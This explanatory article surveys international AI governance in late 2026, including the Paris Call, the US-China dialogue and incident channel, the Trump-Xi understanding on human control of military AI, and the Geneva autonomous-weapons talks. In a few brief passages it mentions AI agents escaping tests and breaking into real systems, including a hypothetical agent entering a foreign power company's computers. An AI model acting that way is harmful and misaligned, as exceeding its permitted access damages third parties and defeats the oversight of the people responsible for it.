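French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders two weeks later.

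The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The testing promise is hard to break if each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also already had testing agreements with the US government. The alerts could matter more, because outsiders learned of most incidents in the summer of 2026 only when those responsible chose to disclose them.

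Macron wants to go further and make agreement to the Call's principles a condition of market access, somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it. Google and Meta earn a lot of money in Europe, so they would have a reason to sign. For now this is only Macron's argument. A market-access rule would also need a clearer text, because the phrase "where appropriate" is too vague to enforce.

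Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded this call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

Wide support for a declaration can be a sign that it requires little of its signatories. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but signed the Indian summit's declaration a year later. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the Indian text "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak took the American signature as evidence that the industry approved of the text, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust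 AI’*.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the treaty to public authorities, but each can choose whether to apply it directly to private companies or address the risks from them in another way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

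The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump is very unlikely to ask the Senate to ratify it. The treaty has no inspectors or court of its own, and its parties report to each other on what they have done. It also sets no technical limits for frontier models, so a state could comply fully and still host a dangerous model.

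### Rival groups around China and the United States

China is setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with tentative headquarters in Shanghai. That summer they still said that work to establish it was speeding up, so the signatures did not mean it was operating.

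The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative has 24 signatories and a nonbinding declaration. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

Countries join these two groups mainly for chips, models and investment, so neither group does much for safeguards. Nothing obvious stops a country from joining both. But each group could later adopt its own ways of testing models, which would make it harder for the other to trust the results.

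The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had a framework called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on their safety practices. G7 ministers updated the reporting rules in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. Although the governments disagree about frontier models, the leaders did agree on measures to protect children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a young user.

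Chinese officials say the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that they will also talk to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A separate organisation in Shanghai is slightly at odds with making the UN the main channel, although China could reply that someone should give poorer countries access to AI and the UN has no money to do so.

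### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it (Taiwan's United Daily News). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

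The United States and China announced this in separate texts. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text used the ordinary name and said the exchange would take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The differences are harmless here, but they show how little the two sides have put in writing together.

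On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the most technical thing they have done so far. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round, and on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. By 5 December there was no clear public sign that it had happened. The two sides have certainly held one round of the dialogue, but it is not publicly known whether they have begun the exchange on testing.

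There was no public sign that the incident channel was working either. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

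Whether a channel is useful depends on these details. If an American company's agent broke out of a test and got into a Chinese power company's computers, the American company would have to notice and tell its government. Officials would then have to decide that the incident qualifies and reach someone in China who is awake, understands the message and believes that it was an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute took up to three days to notice its own agents' activity in July, and a hotline would not have shortened that delay.

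A government may also prefer to keep quiet. American officials, for instance, would have been very unlikely to tell China about the cryptographic weaknesses. The channel is better suited to accidents that the victim will discover anyway, because a prompt warning then does the sender little harm and may keep the victim from mistaking the accident for an attack.

AI safety is an unusual subject for trade talks. Including it there helps because He and Bessent meet often and can speak for their presidents, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that runs out in January. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent's department was one of two bodies that directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures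 the same week (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If the dispute gets worse, the same officials will be conducting it and would have to answer any AI alert.

The two militaries hold their own talks. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

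### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks records the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes two descriptions by Bessent of the agreement between Trump and Xi. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If a general approved an air raid and the drones then chose their own targets, the raid would violate the first version but comply with the second.

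In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says only that AI should stay under human control, and does not mention military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding is much broader but less well documented.

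An oral understanding may also require little of either army. A Pentagon directive already requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, though Trump ordered an update to it in June. The understanding could still help if both sides believed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Commanders who expect the enemy to let machines decide have a strong reason to do the same, but that reason would weaken if they trusted the enemy to wait for a human.

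That trust is currently hard to justify because human involvement is hard to verify and can shrink without anyone breaking a rule. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but probably can do little except agree.

### Autonomous weapons after 13 years of talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding.

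The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. These talks have always worked by consensus, so one military power can hold up a text that every other state wants. The two-year deadline is better than none, but the talks will have lasted 15 years before governments see a draft, which they will still have to accept.

Guterres supports a ban. He said in Bridgetown that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons, and called this extremely dangerous. China has backed international rules on military AI and a UN role in making them in a joint statement with the Netherlands, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. The statement does not commit China to give up any weapon.

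No independent panel assesses the evidence on military AI for the delegates who will write the text. The UN Panel is not allowed to study the subject, and the Bridgetown summit also left it out. The experts in Geneva may know a great deal about weapons, but most of them represent their governments. When they disagree about what a system can do, delegates will have trouble telling whether an objection is technical or made on a government's instructions, as happened with the nuclear test experts in 1959.

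### Why the United States refuses

Trump's main reason is that the United States is ahead. After Xi's visit in September, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead over China at one to two years and said he did not want the two countries to open up their AI to each other. He also suspects that those who want to slow American progress want to take away this lead.

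The other reason is that Trump objects to international rules as such. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch. He is open to some safeguards. In September, technology companies accepted a voluntary code of conduct at a meeting he had called, and Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. But he wants Americans to choose the rules, and his order of 2 June expressly rules out mandatory licences for AI models.

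Bessent also argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. Some company heads reason similarly. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

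Evidence bears on part of Trump's position. Some of the best open models are Chinese, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lag by a few months at cyberattacks. If that lag is typical of other abilities, the American lead is shorter than Trump thinks. His conclusion from the lead is also questionable, because in models of an AI race, a leader that is far ahead has room to be careful. But someone who wants the largest possible lead for its own sake would accept both points and still refuse to slow down, and no panel could show that this preference is mistaken.

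Accusations of copying make cooperation harder. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice during talks in July. One American official called it the main reason for China's progress, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

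The accusation matters for safeguards because testing a model requires access to it. If American officials think Chinese companies learn to copy a model just by questioning it, they will be reluctant to let Chinese testers question it before release. Bessent's planned exchange avoids this problem as long as the two sides share methods and not models.

### Why China refuses

China objects to limits that other countries place on its development. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. On 4 December 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls to create a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

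The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security. The November rule extends the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and it has reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. To China, a proposal for both countries to slow down can therefore look like another restriction, and it would keep the United States ahead. Chinese leaders have not said this so bluntly, but it would explain why they speak readily about human control and say little about pausing.

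In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. So it accepts that some models are too dangerous to sell freely, but disagrees about who should decide which ones.

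Chip controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Alibaba is now training its next model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As Chinese developers rely more on Chinese chips, any count of those chips will depend more on records that China controls. On the other hand, if the controls keep computing power out of China, the United States could offer to ease them in exchange for a deal, though Trump has said he is not looking for that kind of deal.

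### Why smaller states want a universal forum

At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of them lead countries that build no frontier models. Gill said before the summit that developers work in a few places but the risks can spread anywhere.

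Barbados, for example, has no seat in the US-China dialogue and would not receive an alert sent through the incident channel. If an AI agent attacked its banks, Barbados would need people who could respond, and they are scarce in small and poor countries. According to World Bank figures that Gill cited, rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

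Smaller states also want to use AI, and Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use it on its own terms. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors so that countries could share a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building capacity, and the UN supports a network of 27 training and research centres. A government can ask for such things in a forum where it has a vote, but when it negotiates alone with a large company or one of the two leading powers, it has to take more or less what they offer.

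The states with the models can ignore a universal forum, which is its obvious weakness. The United States still participates, but only barely, with an adviser in Geneva and a senior diplomat due in Bridgetown. Smaller states have some leverage if they act together. They can require safety tests for AI systems that they buy or that are sold in their markets, as Macron proposes. A few also control something the large powers need. The Netherlands has ASML, and its foreign minister has rejected an American bill to further restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China, saying the decision is for the Netherlands to make.

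### Which commitments rest on expert findings

Expert work has influenced what governments discuss more than what they have promised. The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the same risks come up in forum after forum, and thought this was partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. Both reports describe weak testing and poor information about incidents, the same problems that the Bridgetown aims and the Paris Call address. The words "where appropriate" and the lack of deadlines seem to be concessions made to get companies to sign.

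Events and companies probably did more than any panel to bring about the incident channel. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. In the week before Xi's visit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing warnings, and the heads of several AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. Bessent was already working on the channel in the trade talks by then, so the companies may have supported the idea rather than started it. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach also came out that week, too late to have prompted the work on the channel.

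States bargain over where the dialogue meets, what it calls the technology and how much each side reveals. Membership of the Chinese and American groups, the chip rules and the Shenzhen understanding are also matters of bargaining. Bargaining is unavoidable where states want different things, but an agreement that rests only on bargaining gives its parties no agreed reason to change it when the facts change. None of the new declarations appears to have anything like the Montreal Protocol's clause for tightening limits after each scientific review.

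Experts could fill some of the technical gaps before governments reach a broad agreement. The American and Chinese governments could ask a small joint group to define a reportable incident, for example as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a real system in the other country. The group could also set a reporting deadline and rehearse with an invented incident to check that someone responds to reports. Unlike the seismologists' trials before the test ban, this rehearsal would take only an afternoon.
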